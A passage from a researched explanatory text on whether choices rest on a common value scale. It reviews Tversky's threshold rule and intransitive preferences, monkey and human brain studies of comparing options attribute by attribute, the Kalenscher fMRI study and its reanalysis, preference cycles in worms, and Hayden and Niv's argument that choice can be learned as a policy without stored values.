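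Tversky called such a rule a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the person considers the attributes in a fixed order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. "Semiorder" means that differences below a threshold count as ties. Without the threshold the rule would be transitive, because the person would rank the gambles by probability. With it, two differences that each count as ties can add up to one that exceeds the threshold. Tversky's everyday example is a car buyer who adds accessories to a $2,089 car one by one because each seems cheap. When the price reaches $2,593, he might prefer the basic car, because he would not pay $504 for the extras together.

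A cycle appears only when the threshold lies between the small gaps and the large one. If the person ignored differences below 2 points, she would take the safer gamble from every pair, and if she ignored differences below 10, she would always take the larger prize. Either way her choices would be transitive. An experimenter looking for cycles therefore has to choose gaps that suit each person's threshold.

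The threshold may also vary from one choice to the next. If it is below 3 points 40 per cent of the time, between 3 and 6 points 20 per cent of the time and above 6 points 40 per cent of the time, this person chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These choices form a majority cycle, even though 80 per cent of the time her threshold is one that would give a consistent ranking if it stayed fixed. The three probabilities add up to only 1.8, so a test of the triangle inequality would not detect the cycle.

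The priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006, is a more specific rule of this type. For gambles without losses, a person first compares the worst outcomes and stops if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. If not, she compares the chances of the worst outcome and stops if they differ by at least 10 percentage points. If neither difference is large enough, she takes the gamble with the largest prize.

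In gambles A, B and C the worst outcome is winning nothing, and the probabilities of winning differ by at most 6 percentage points, so the heuristic ranks them by prize and produces no cycle. The imaging study also included gamble E, a 41 per cent chance of $400. The heuristic chooses A over C and C over E, but it chooses E over A because E's probability of winning is 12 points higher. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) show that a 10-point threshold also produces a cycle in a set of gambles from Tversky's experiments.

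Tversky treats the lexicographic semiorder as a limiting case of the additive difference model, in which one difference function stays at zero up to the threshold. The tenant's table and the threshold rule can therefore produce the same cycle, but only the table uses a common currency in Sripada's loose sense, because the threshold rule never trades probability against money. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* presents this as an advantage, since such rules can still reach a decision when no common unit exists.

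Three choices can't show whether someone uses the threshold rule or adds up points, but changing the prize might. If gamble A paid $5,000 instead of $500, someone using the threshold rule would still choose C over A, because the gap in probability would still be 6 percentage points. Someone who added up points would switch to A once the prize was large enough.

### Tversky's experiments

Tversky used this reasoning to design gambles that should produce cycles. His five gambles ranged in equal steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to overlook.

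In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard undergraduates mostly took the larger prize when the gambles were one step apart but the better odds when they were four steps apart. Tversky brought these eight back once a week for five weeks, and each chose between every pair 20 times. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. In statistical tests of each person's choices, the violations were significant for five of the eight, and the threshold rule failed for only one.

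One student explained that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles differed slightly and the higher probability when they differed a lot. When asked whether this could make his preferences intransitive, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

Tversky also varied the spacing of the gambles with 36 other students. Thirteen of them showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability, as one would expect if fewer people ignored the wider gaps. Eight showed it when he reduced the steps in payoff from 25 cents to 10 cents.

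A second experiment used hypothetical college applicants, with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Fifteen of 36 students relied on ability only when the difference in ability was large. Tversky estimated how large the difference had to be for each of these students and built new profiles around that threshold. Their choices were intransitive in 30.7 per cent of the sets of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the best-fitting transitive model.

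Tversky selected people who already showed the pattern, so his results indicate that such cycles can occur, but not that they are common. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

The first student chose the riskiest gamble over the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle one over the safest 60 per cent, and the safest over the riskiest 85 per cent. These choices form a majority cycle, and as proportions they add up to 2.15, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. But with 20 repetitions of each pair, the excess is less than one standard error, so a person who switched between transitive rankings could easily have produced the same numbers.

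*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) likewise notes that early replications supported Tversky, while more recent research cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. It presents a simplified additive difference model that can predict either transitive or intransitive choices. Doubt about how often people form cycles therefore doesn't count against attribute-by-attribute comparison, which produces no cycles when the weights are fixed.

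### The order of looking

People who compare options attribute by attribute might also look up information that way, checking the rents of two flats before their sizes. In 2006 Lesley Fellows tested this by having people choose between rental flats, uncovering facts such as the rent or the noise level on a board. People with damage to the vmPFC mostly looked up several facts about one flat before moving to the next. Healthy people, and people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, mostly looked up one attribute across several flats.

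People without a working vmPFC searched flat by flat. This is surprising if the vmPFC combines attributes into a value, because losing it might then make whole flats harder to assess and lead people to compare one attribute at a time. But they may not have worked out a value for each flat. They may have lost the ability to plan a comparison and read through the facts as the board grouped them.

*Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* (Perkins, Gillis and Rich, 2024) reports the order in which two macaques looked at information about their options. Each option was a drink of sugar water, with one vertical bar showing its sweetness and another showing the probability of receiving it. Before choosing, both monkeys moved their gaze between the two sweetness bars, or between the two probability bars, significantly more often than between the two bars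 of one option, even though the bars of one option were closer together. Both types of movement increased when the choice was harder, especially those between matching bars.

These gaze patterns cover only some of the choices, because one monkey looked at two or more bars before choosing in about 39 per cent of trials and the other in about 16 per cent. Each monkey also had a favourite attribute, with one looking more at sweetness and the other at probability. A monkey that mostly looked at sweetness bars would often shift its gaze from one sweetness bar to the other, whether or not it was comparing them.

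The monkeys also learned something about the options before looking directly at either. In a later experiment by Perkins and Rich with the same two animals, one option was sometimes better on both attributes. In those trials, one monkey looked first at the better option 76.5 per cent of the time and the other 68.5 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent. They must have judged the bars with peripheral vision, which an eye tracker cannot record.

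The order in which the tenant looks at the information does not determine the order in which she calculates either. She could read both rents and then both sizes while keeping a running total for each flat, or read about one flat at a time and compare the rents from memory.

### What the monkeys compared

Perkins and colleagues tested more directly which calculation the monkeys made. A bar's colour showed whether taller or shorter meant a sweeter or more probable drink. Two bars are harder to compare or combine when they follow different conventions, because one has to be reversed. A monkey that first combined the sweetness and probability of each option should therefore make more mistakes when the mismatch was between the two bars of one option, whereas a monkey that compared sweetness with sweetness should make more mistakes when it was between the sweetness bars of the two options.

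The two monkeys completed 57,082 and 65,384 trials. Perkins and colleagues measured accuracy when one option was better on both attributes, so the correct choice did not depend on how much the monkey cared about each. Both monkeys were less accurate when the bars for the same attribute followed different conventions in the two options. The monkeys made few or no extra mistakes when only the two bars within each option followed different conventions. Both arrangements contained two bars of each convention, so a general difficulty with reversed bars cannot explain the result.

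The effect was strong in one monkey (p < 0.001) and much weaker in the other (p = 0.03). It appeared again in both monkeys when Perkins and Rich tested them at least two years later. Choices across all trials, including those with no objectively better option, were also more variable when matching attributes followed different conventions.

This is better evidence for attribute-wise comparison than the order of looking, because it concerns mistakes that only one of the two calculations should cause. But the task may have encouraged the monkeys to compare attributes, since judging which of two bars is taller is easier than combining a sweetness and a probability. Perkins and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out the monkeys having compared overall values as well.

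The results also do not imply that the monkeys' preferences would form cycles, because a monkey can compare attributes and still choose as if each drink had a value that did not depend on the alternatives. Perkins and colleagues considered three models of the monkeys' choices, based on differences between attributes, logarithms of their ratios, and expected sugar. In all three, the monkey chooses as if each option had its own value. This includes the log-ratio model, because the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms. In the later experiment, a model that added sweetness and probability with fixed weights fitted the choices better than one that multiplied them.

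### Comparison signals in neurons

Perkins and Rich recorded 322 neurons in the OFC while the monkeys made these choices, and found that the neurons responded to the attribute the monkey was looking at rather than to the option's combined value. The recordings also showed signs of a comparison. About 200 milliseconds after the monkey looked at a sweetness bar, neurons that fired more when that bar showed higher sweetness tended to fire less when the other option was sweeter. Across neurons, these two effects had a correlation of −0.47. When the monkey looked at a probability bar, the correlation between the effects of the two options' probabilities was −0.86. The effects of a single option's two attributes showed no such relationship.

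The comparison depended on where the monkey was looking: when its gaze shifted from one sweetness bar to the other, the average effects of the two bars on firing reversed within about 200 milliseconds. Perkins and Rich found no opposition between attributes when they ignored gaze and sorted the bars only by which option the monkey chose. To check that the monkeys' habit of looking at better options had not created the result, they simulated neurons whose firing did not depend on gaze. Fewer than 1.5 per cent of these appeared to be affected by gaze.

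At any moment, no more than 10 per cent of the real neurons responded significantly to an attribute in a way that depended on where the monkey was looking. The correlations come from neurons that responded significantly to at least one of the two attributes, but Perkins and Rich found the same relationship across all the neurons.

About 10 per cent of neurons responded in the same direction to the sweetness and the probability of the option the monkey chose, as value neurons would, but almost none did this for the option it rejected. Comparing the options' combined values would require such responses for both. Perkins and Rich therefore suggest that these neurons signal the outcome the monkey expects once it has decided. The timing of other responses fits this. Early in a trial, up to 20 per cent of neurons distinguished the better sweetness or probability from the worse one, whichever option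 it belonged to. About half a second later, more of them distinguished the attributes of the chosen option from those of the rejected one.

How an experimenter presents the options may determine which signal appears. Tversky predicted that people would evaluate whole options when they saw the options one at a time, and compare attributes when they saw the attributes one at a time. His example was political campaigns, in which either each candidate presents a full programme or all the candidates address each issue in turn.

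Perkins and Rich describe a monkey experiment that is consistent with this. When the first two cues showed the same attribute of different options, OFC neurons responded to them in opposite directions. When the first two cues showed different attributes of one option, the neurons responded in the same direction, as they would if they were adding the attributes into a combined value. The OFC may therefore support both procedures.

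Even if the OFC compares options attribute by attribute, other brain regions may compare their combined values. Perkins and Rich consider the evidence for comparison of combined values stronger in the vmPFC than in the OFC. *Excitatory-inhibitory tone shapes decision strategies in a hierarchical neural network model* describes a sequence in which the OFC can encode attributes separately before the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex integrates them into a choice signal.

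Researchers still need to measure the shape of the difference function to know whether attribute-by-attribute comparison in the brain could cause preference cycles. Perkins and Rich describe the neural signal as a weighted subtraction of one attribute from its counterpart in the other option. Such a signal cannot cause a cycle if the weights stay fixed. Their analysis fitted straight lines to the firing rates, so it could show that neurons compare attributes but was not designed to detect a threshold or a curve. Researchers could test for either by checking whether doubling the gap in sweetness doubles the response.

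### Competition between attributes

In 2014, Hunt, Dolan and Behrens, in *Hierarchical competitions subserving multi-attribute choice*, found that a model with competition at more than one level best explained how people chose between options with several attributes. In this model, the options inhibit each other on each attribute, and the results feed into a competition between whole options. The attributes also compete for influence over the choice. Activity in the striatum, parietal cortex and prefrontal cortex reflected competition within attributes, competition between attributes and the selection of an option.

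Competition between attributes could make the difference functions nonlinear. In a simple illustration, which is not Hunt and colleagues' model, each attribute's weight is its share of the total difference between two flats. Flat F is better than E by €80 on size, and E is better by €20 on light and €60 on quiet. The differences total €160, so the weights are 0.5 for size, 0.125 for light and 0.375 for quiet. Each difference is multiplied by its weight. F scores 40 for size, and E scores 2.5 for light and 22.5 for quiet, so F wins by 40 to 25. G beats F and E beats G by the same margin.

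Multiplying each difference by its share of the total is the same as squaring it and dividing by that total, so the result is the same cycle that squared differences produced. With only two attributes, the flat with the larger advantage would always win, so there would be no cycle.

On a brain scan, attribute-by-attribute comparison can easily look like a comparison of whole values. *Integrated value competition*, a brain map from the 2014 study that Laurence Hunt shared in 2016, adds two differences between the chosen option and the best rejected one, one for each attribute. With equal weights, this sum equals the difference between the two options' summed values. The map can therefore show where activity follows the chosen option's overall advantage, but not whether the brain ever calculated the value of either option.

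Hunt and Hayden, in *A distributed, hierarchical and recurrent framework for reward-based choice*, argue that some correlates of value in the brain may arise this way, from many small competitions across several regions. In the tenant's case, a region that only added up one flat's advantages over the other in size and rent would be more active when that flat was much better. A researcher could mistake this activity for a value signal even if no neuron encoded either flat's value.

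## Brain activity in people who choose intransitively

Kalenscher, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, scanned the brains of 31 people at the University of Amsterdam while they made choices modelled on Tversky's experiment. Four were excluded because they moved their heads too much. The five gambles ran in equal steps from A, a 29 per cent chance of $500, to E, a 41 per cent chance of $400. They included the three from the threshold example. The dollars were play money, worth one euro cent each.

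Participants saw each of the ten possible pairs 20 times and had four seconds to choose. The computer played only one of the chosen gambles, after the scan, so brain activity during the task could not be a reaction to winning or losing. In another 240 trials, used as controls, the two gambles differed only in prize or only in probability, and every participant consistently took the better one. They could therefore see a gap of 3 percentage points, so anyone who disregarded such a gap in the main task had not simply overlooked it.

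### Who chose intransitively

The researchers counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it in more than 60 per cent of trials, and as indifferent if the share was between 40 and 60 per cent. They then divided the smallest change to her choices that would remove every cycle by the largest change anyone could need. The resulting intransitivity index runs from 0, for someone with no cycles, to 1.

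A consistent person who makes mistakes can also score above 0. To allow for this, the researchers simulated 25,000 people who chose rationally but with errors, and fewer than 5 per cent scored above 0.3. Of the 27 real participants, 17 scored above 0.3, compared with the one or two expected from such errors alone. However, this comparison depends on how realistic the simulated errors are, and a person who switches between several consistent rankings might score higher than one who makes occasional slips.

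Kalenscher and colleagues give the choices of one participant as an illustration. She (or he) chose A over B every time, B over C 80 per cent of the time, and A over C only 5 per cent of the time, which means C over A 95 per cent of the time. These proportions can be put into the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) = 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.75

The same participant's choices among B, C and D add up to 2.59, and those among C, D and E to 2.50, both above the limit of 2. Tversky's first student reached 2.15.

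Chance is a poor explanation for this participant's choices, even though the researchers picked the participant because the pattern was so clear, and someone among 27 people will always look extreme. With 20 trials per pair, a sum of 2.75 means that 55 of 60 choices went around the cycle in the same direction. If the true probabilities added up to no more than 2, the chance of 55 or more would be at most about six in a million. Five gambles form ten sets of three, each with two possible directions, so 27 people provide 540 opportunities for such a result, and the chance of seeing even one is at most about 0.3 per cent. This calculation assumes that choices are independent, which may not be quite true of someone whose preferences drift during an hour in a scanner.

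The person also chose each option in the cycle over the next in more than half of the trials, so a single ranking with mistakes in fewer than half of the trials cannot explain the cycle. Noise in a context-free value is not a plausible cause of the cycle in this one person.

### From richer to safer gambles

The participant used as an example chose the gamble with the larger prize in 80 to 100 per cent of trials when the two gambles were one step apart, but in only 5 to 25 per cent when they were two steps apart. A threshold between 3 and 6 percentage points would produce this reversal.

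The 17 people with high scores shifted in the same way, but more gradually. On average they preferred the richer gamble when the two were neighbours, and this preference weakened with distance until they preferred the safer one. Kalenscher and colleagues interpret this using Tversky's additive difference model, with one S-shaped curve for differences in prize and another for differences in probability. In their account, the prize counts for more than the probability when both differences are small, and for less when both are large.

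Among the ten participants with low scores, five seemed to choose the larger prize throughout, four the better odds, and one chose arbitrarily. The first nine might still have compared gambles attribute by attribute, as the others did, but with a threshold outside the range of the experiment, so their choices don't show that they gave each gamble a value of its own.

### A measure of desirability that depends on the pair

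To look for cycles in the brain, the researchers needed a number for how attractive each gamble was in each pair. They used the log odds of choosing it, which they call its context-dependent desirability:

d(x beside y) = ln[ P(x over y) / P(y over x) ]

The illustrative participant chose B over C 80 per cent of the time, so B's desirability relative to C was ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. She chose B over D 11 per cent of the time, so B's desirability relative to D was −2.09. The other gamble in each pair has the same number with the opposite sign.

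A gamble's desirability on this measure depends on its partner even for someone whose choices are consistent. In a common version of the random utility model, the log odds are proportional to the difference between two fixed values, so a middling gamble scores above zero beside a worse one and below zero beside a better one. Intransitive choice shows up only when the scores are added around a loop of pairs. With fixed values they would add up to zero, but for this participant the scores for B beside C, C beside D and D beside B add up to 1.39 + 2.20 + 2.09 = 5.68.

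The researchers then looked for brain activity in the 17 high scorers that rose or fell with the desirability of the chosen gamble. As desirability increased, activity rose in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the putamen, which is part of the striatum, and fell in the vmPFC and the medial prefrontal cortex.

Next they compared brain activity when participants chose one gamble from a pair with activity when participants chose the other. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, for example, activity was higher for the first gamble than for the second, and higher for the second than for the third, but lower for the first than for the third. They concluded that the value signals in these regions were intransitive, and speculated that people's cyclic choices come from "truly context-dependent, intransitive valuation" rather than from noise in a stable ranking.

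### Whether the value signals were intransitive

The cyclic pattern of activity is not independent evidence for this conclusion. The researchers selected regions whose activity followed the desirability measure, which was already cyclic in these participants, and then plotted activity from those regions in the same trials. They acknowledge that any region whose activity correlates with the measure will also show an intransitive pattern, and present the plot as an illustration of this. An independent test would select the regions using other people's scans, or half of the trials, and look for the cycle in the remaining data.

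The researchers also used a lenient threshold. They accepted any cluster of at least five neighbouring points with p-values below 0.001, without correcting for the number of points they tested. A scan at this resolution has roughly 50,000 points inside the brain, so about 50 would fall below 0.001 by chance. Because the researchers smoothed the images, neighbouring points tend to pass together, which makes a chance cluster of five more likely than if the points were independent. Some of the reported regions may be false positives, although several had turned up in earlier studies of value.

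Another difficulty is that high desirability usually goes with an easy choice. If a participant chooses the same gamble from a pair 95 per cent of the time, its desirability is 2.94 in 19 of 20 trials. If she chooses it 60 per cent of the time, its desirability when chosen is only 0.41. The analysis partly corrects for this by treating the two possible choices from each pair as separate events, so any effect of the pair's difficulty on both largely cancels. But the effect can't cancel when a participant always made the same choice from a pair, as the illustrative participant did with A and B.

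Choosing a gamble one normally rejects also differs from choosing the usual one in more than value, since it may involve hesitation, a slip or a change of mind. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which had no time limit, healthy people took 2.3 seconds on average to choose the item they generally ranked higher and 6.4 seconds to choose the one they ranked lower. If a person's choices formed a cycle, a region that was more active whenever she made her usual choice would show the same cycle, even if it didn't represent value. The comparison is least reliable for the strongest preferences, because a person who chose one gamble 95 per cent of the time chose the other in only one trial.

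The scans therefore add little to what the choices had already shown. For the illustrative participant, some step between seeing the gambles and pressing the button must depend on which two gambles are offered together. That step could be valuing each gamble, comparing prizes and probabilities, or making the choice itself, and a measure calculated from choices cannot show which.

### The negative sign in the vmPFC

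The vmPFC result was unexpected, because activity there usually rises with the value of the chosen option. Kalenscher and colleagues suggest that the activity may have tracked the gamble the person turned down, since other studies had linked medial prefrontal regions to thoughts about what might have happened after a different choice. Their measure can't test this, because the two gambles in a pair have opposite scores. Any signal that falls with the desirability of the chosen gamble also rises with the desirability of the rejected one.

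Noise in a value signal is another possible explanation, though the researchers think it unlikely. They assume that when a participant chooses a gamble she normally rejects, its value in her brain is still low and she has made a mistake in carrying out the choice. If its value had briefly risen instead, the vmPFC might have been more active in those trials, and the sign would be negative. In some versions of the random utility model, the winning value is higher on average when the worse option wins. Kurtz-David and colleagues also found an effect in this direction, with higher vmPFC activity in more inconsistent choices. Noise would not explain the positive sign in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and it could not by itself have produced the illustrative participant's choices. It might still explain part of a result averaged over 17 people, if some of them had stable rankings.

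### Regions that followed the weight of each attribute

To look for activity related to the rule behind the cycles, the researchers also estimated from each participant's choices how much the differences in prize and probability counted in each pair. Activity in the right posterior insula, a region folded beneath the side of the brain, rose with the weight of the prize relative to the probability. It was highest for neighbouring gambles and declined as they grew further apart. The posterior cingulate cortex showed the opposite pattern.

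The problem of easy choices is less of a concern for this result. As the distance grew, the participants as a group shifted from preferring the richer gamble to preferring the safer one. Their choices should therefore have been hardest at intermediate distances, but activity in both regions changed steadily across the whole range.

The size of the gap is a more serious alternative explanation. The safer gamble's advantage in average payoff also grew with distance, from $4.75 for neighbouring gambles to $19 for A and E. The control trials included small and large gaps but did not require participants to weigh one attribute against another. Activity in neither region differed significantly between small and large gaps in these trials. This supports the researchers' interpretation, though with so few participants the study could have missed an effect.

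Even if the insula and the posterior cingulate reflect how much each attribute counts, researchers can't tell the shape of the weighting curves from the scans. Kalenscher and colleagues found almost the same activity when they repeated the analysis with straight lines instead of S-shaped curves. Whether attribute-wise comparison produces cycles depends on that shape, so the evidence in this experiment that it does comes from the participants' choices.

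### The 2015 reanalysis

Brown and colleagues reanalysed the original choices, objecting that the intransitivity index was not based on any model of how people choose. For each person they compared four models with an unconstrained one that allows any choice probabilities. Two are the familiar transitive models, in which the person either uses a new ranking for each choice or keeps a single ranking and makes some mistakes. The other two use the threshold rule, which is either drawn anew for each choice or kept fixed and followed with some mistakes. They summarised each comparison as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the choices are under one model than under the other, and counted anything above about 3.16 as strong evidence.

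They found that models allowing intransitivity described seven people best and transitive models described 14, with nine undecided. Their table also gives each person's score on the original index:

| Best description | Index of 0.3 or more | Index below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive rankings, drawn anew for each choice | 3 | 3 |
| One transitive ranking, with mistakes | 0 | 8 |
| Threshold rules, drawn anew for each choice | 3 | 1 |
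| Unconstrained model | 3 | 0 |
| Undecided | 9 | 0 |

The reanalysis covers 30 people, 18 of them above the cut-off, while the original paper covers 27, with 17 above it. Brown and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have included some people whom the original researchers excluded, because head movement can make a scan unusable without affecting the record of choices.

The index therefore identified consistent people well but inconsistent people poorly. Of the 18 people it classed as intransitive, only six were best described by a model that allows cycles, and three were best described by a transitive one. One of those three scored 0.42, while someone whose choices provided very strong evidence against both transitive models scored only 0.30.

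Yet two of the nine undecided people made choices that were hundreds of times less probable under either transitive model than under the unconstrained one. They count as undecided because the unconstrained model did not clearly beat the threshold rules, which also allow cycles. Together with the six, they bring the number of people with strong evidence against both kinds of transitive preference to eight of the 30, more than a quarter. For the other seven undecided people, the evidence slightly favoured randomly drawn transitive rankings and was strongly against both threshold models.

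The two tests of transitivity also disagreed for some people. One person's choices counted strongly against randomly drawn rankings but in favour of a single ranking with mistakes. Another's counted against the single ranking, with a Bayes factor of 0.11, but weakly in favour of randomly drawn rankings. A researcher using only one test would have classed these two people differently depending on the test.

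The model with one fixed threshold did worse than the unconstrained model for all 30 people. Those who used thresholds probably changed them from trial to trial, in which case their choices were both intransitive and noisy.

The reanalysis affects the brain results because the original researchers averaged activity over everyone above the cut-off. If about half of that group had transitive preferences that varied, the average mixes two kinds of people. Brown and colleagues recommend dropping the index, restricting the brain analysis to people whose choices clearly fit one model, and scanning more people if that leaves too few. They also suggest comparing brain activity between people whose rankings change and people who have one ranking but make mistakes. Kalenscher supplied the data and reviewed the commentary, and he and his colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

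A related argument concerned another experiment, in which people compared options in a perceptual task. Davis-Stober et al. objected that the apparent violations of rationality were an artefact of pooling the data. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) defended their finding that people's estimates of one option's attributes change with the attributes of its competitors.

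### Later evidence

No one seems to have repeated the Amsterdam experiment in a scanner. Kurtz-David and colleagues measured inconsistency choice by choice, but their participants chose from budgets, so we can't tell from those choices whether anyone had a majority cycle between pairs.

Other behavioural data suggest that intransitive choices between gambles are real but uncommon. When Yu and colleagues compared patients with healthy people, four of the 20 healthy people and one of the ten patients with frontal damage outside the ventromedial region significantly violated the triangle inequality for gambles. There were no significant violations for artworks and only one for chocolate bars. Gambles vary on two explicit attributes, which may make them easier to compare one attribute at a time. The rate could be lower than in the reanalysis because the Amsterdam gambles were spaced to bring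 out cycles.

Most people may also choose consistently because they remember taking A over B and B over C, and so take A over C. *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions* tested this in people with and without damage to the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus. If memory prevented cycles, they should have become rarer as people made more choices, but they did not in either group. The researchers attribute the cycles to random error in constructing each option's value, but counting cycles in sets of three can't distinguish such errors from a stable intransitive preference.

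The clearest link between neurons and a majority cycle comes from worms. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms at the centre of a dish with a different attractive substance on each side. They compared 28 options this way, mostly odours and salts at various concentrations. Of the 243 sets of three different substances they could classify with confidence, only about 3 per cent were fully intransitive.

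One cycle held up over many repetitions. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The group could have shown this cycle even if each worm had a fixed ranking, as long as the rankings differed between worms, as they did with the three flatmates. The researchers therefore retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl, and most now went to diacetyl.

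They then filled the air in the dish with one odour and measured how strongly another attracted the worms. A little diacetyl in the background weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole, and a moderate amount turned it into repulsion. Trimethylthiazole in the background had no effect on their attraction to diacetyl. This asymmetry is essential, because if each odour had weakened the other equally, their order would have stayed the same.

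The researchers used a fluorescent protein to record the activity of individual sensory neurons. A pair of neurons called AWC, whose activity makes the worm turn and change course, became significantly more active in response to trimethylthiazole only when diacetyl was also present. AWC showed no such increase in the reverse arrangement. Diacetyl may therefore change the worm's response to trimethylthiazole in the neurons that detect the odours, before the worm could have valued each odour and compared the two values.

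## Whether choices are made from the recorded value signal

A neuron that fires more for better options may still play no part in choosing between them. The tenant might stay longer at viewings of flats she likes, so a letting agent could predict her choice by timing her visits, but she doesn't use those times to decide. Most evidence for value signals in the brain is also correlational. Hayden and Niv argue that such evidence cannot establish that the brain computes values at all. Other researchers have changed brain activity directly, or studied people with brain damage, to see whether choices change too.

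### Why so many signals correlate with value

Hayden and Niv start from the fact that experimenters cannot directly observe what a drop of juice is worth to a monkey, so they infer its value from the monkey's choices. Anything that influences those choices will therefore correlate with the inferred value. If a monkey looks longer at one picture, and looking longer makes it choose that picture more often, neurons that respond to attention will appear to respond to value.

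Good options also arouse an animal more, and it may move more vigorously to get them. Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. For example, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad showed that a planned eye movement could not explain the activity of the neurons they recorded. But a monkey can shift its attention without moving its eyes, and Hayden and Niv think no experiment can control for such shifts.

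A neuron might also respond to which outcome is on offer rather than to how good it is. If a neuron fired at an arbitrary rate for each of three outcomes, the rates could fall in six orders. One order rises with value and another falls with it, so a third of such neurons would look like value cells. With four outcomes, one in twelve would. The problem is smaller when experimenters offer each juice in many amounts, because arbitrary rates would rarely track value across all of them. Still, Hayden and Niv cite research that measured identity and value separately and found that activity in the human OFC tracked the outcome's identity.

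Hayden and Niv also doubt that preferences are a reliable guide to value. Researchers can make people prefer an item by directing more of their attention to it, and activity in the OFC changes along with the preference. If the item's value stayed the same, the OFC was following preference rather than value. An economist might object that the attention did change the item's value, because an item is worth whatever a person will give up for it. Hayden and Niv reply that if value never differs from preference, no experiment could distinguish a value neuron from a preference neuron.

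This argument limits what recordings can prove, but it isn't evidence that the brain lacks values. The same argument applies to attribute-wise comparison, since a neuron that seems to subtract one drink's sweetness from another's might instead be responding to how strongly each sweetness bar attracts the monkey's attention.

### Learning a policy without values

Hayden and Niv use reinforcement learning to show that an animal could choose well without values. In an actor-critic model, the actor holds a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. The critic learns how much reward to expect from the situation, averaged over the actions the agent takes. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than the critic expected, and less likely to repeat one that brings less.

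Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An agent that tries them equally often comes to expect 2.25 drops. The first two actions fall short of this by 1.25 and 0.25 drops, and the other two exceed it by 0.75, so the agent shifts towards the third and fourth. Its expectation then rises towards 3 drops, and the second action's shortfall grows to almost a whole drop. Although the third and fourth actions are equally good, if the agent happens to choose the third more often early on, the third is reinforced more often and its lead grows.

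In Hayden and Niv's illustration, the actor's weights for the four actions might be 0, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.2 partway through learning, and 0, 0, 1 and 0 at the end. The third and fourth actions bring the same reward but have very different weights. Partway through, the fourth action's weight is closer to the second's than to the third's, although the second action brings a drop less juice. Nobody could work out the sizes of the rewards from these weights, yet by the end the agent earns as much juice as possible.

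The lost information would matter if the third action became unavailable. The other three all have final weights of 0, so the agent would be as likely to choose the first action as the fourth, at least until it learned more. An agent that had stored values would choose the fourth immediately. Experiments that offer familiar options in new combinations can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of agent.

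Policy learning does not by itself produce preference cycles. If each action has the same weight in every situation, the weights rank the actions, though perhaps wrongly or with ties. A cycle could arise if the agent learned a separate policy for each pair of options, because its choice between A and C would then not depend on its choices between A and B and between B and C. However, if all the rewards were on one scale, learning would push the three policies towards the same ranking. Sripada's reply to critics of the common currency relies on this single scale. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning presupposes such a scale, but argue that the rewards need not have the consistency that economists require of values.

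An actor-critic model could also explain some of the recordings from the OFC. Once the agent always takes the best action, the critic's estimate of reward equals the value of the option the agent will choose. A neuron that encoded this estimate would look like a chosen value cell without contributing directly to the choice. Offer value cells are harder to explain this way, because their activity follows the value of one juice whether or not the monkey chooses it.

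Hayden and Niv cite a 2011 experiment by Li and Daw as evidence that people learn policies. People in the experiment chose between two options and then saw the outcomes of both. Their choices and the learning signals in their striatum suggested that they updated the two options in opposite directions, as if they were learning how much to favour one over the other, whereas someone learning values would update each option according to its own outcome. This result is consistent with learning a policy, but also with storing a difference in value, which would count as a common currency under Sripada's loose definition.

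### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test of value coding, based on an experiment by Rich and Wallis (2016). Rich and Wallis showed monkeys pictures that signalled one of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, and trained classifiers to identify the amount from activity in the OFC. The classifiers performed better than chance, but they could have done so even if the activity represented four distinct outcomes with no common scale. Under the proposed test, if the activity encodes value, two pictures that each signal 0.05 ml should together produce the same pattern as one picture that signals 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the two together.

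Hayden and Niv wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested whether the values of two parts add up. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues' experiment with bundles, from the same year, didn't test this either. It tested whether responses in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) follow value as it changes.

A neuron that only counted drops would pass the test as Hayden and Niv describe it, so the test should also combine different goods. If a monkey treats one drop of apple juice as worth three drops of water, a drop of each should produce the same activity as four drops of water in a neuron that encodes value. This prediction assumes that values add up exactly, but they did not when Cross and colleagues asked people to bid for bundles. It would be safer to compare each combination with a single reward that the monkey finds equally attractive.

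A signal that passed the test would be much harder to explain as attention, identity or movement, but the monkey might still not have used it to choose.

### Two models and one striatum

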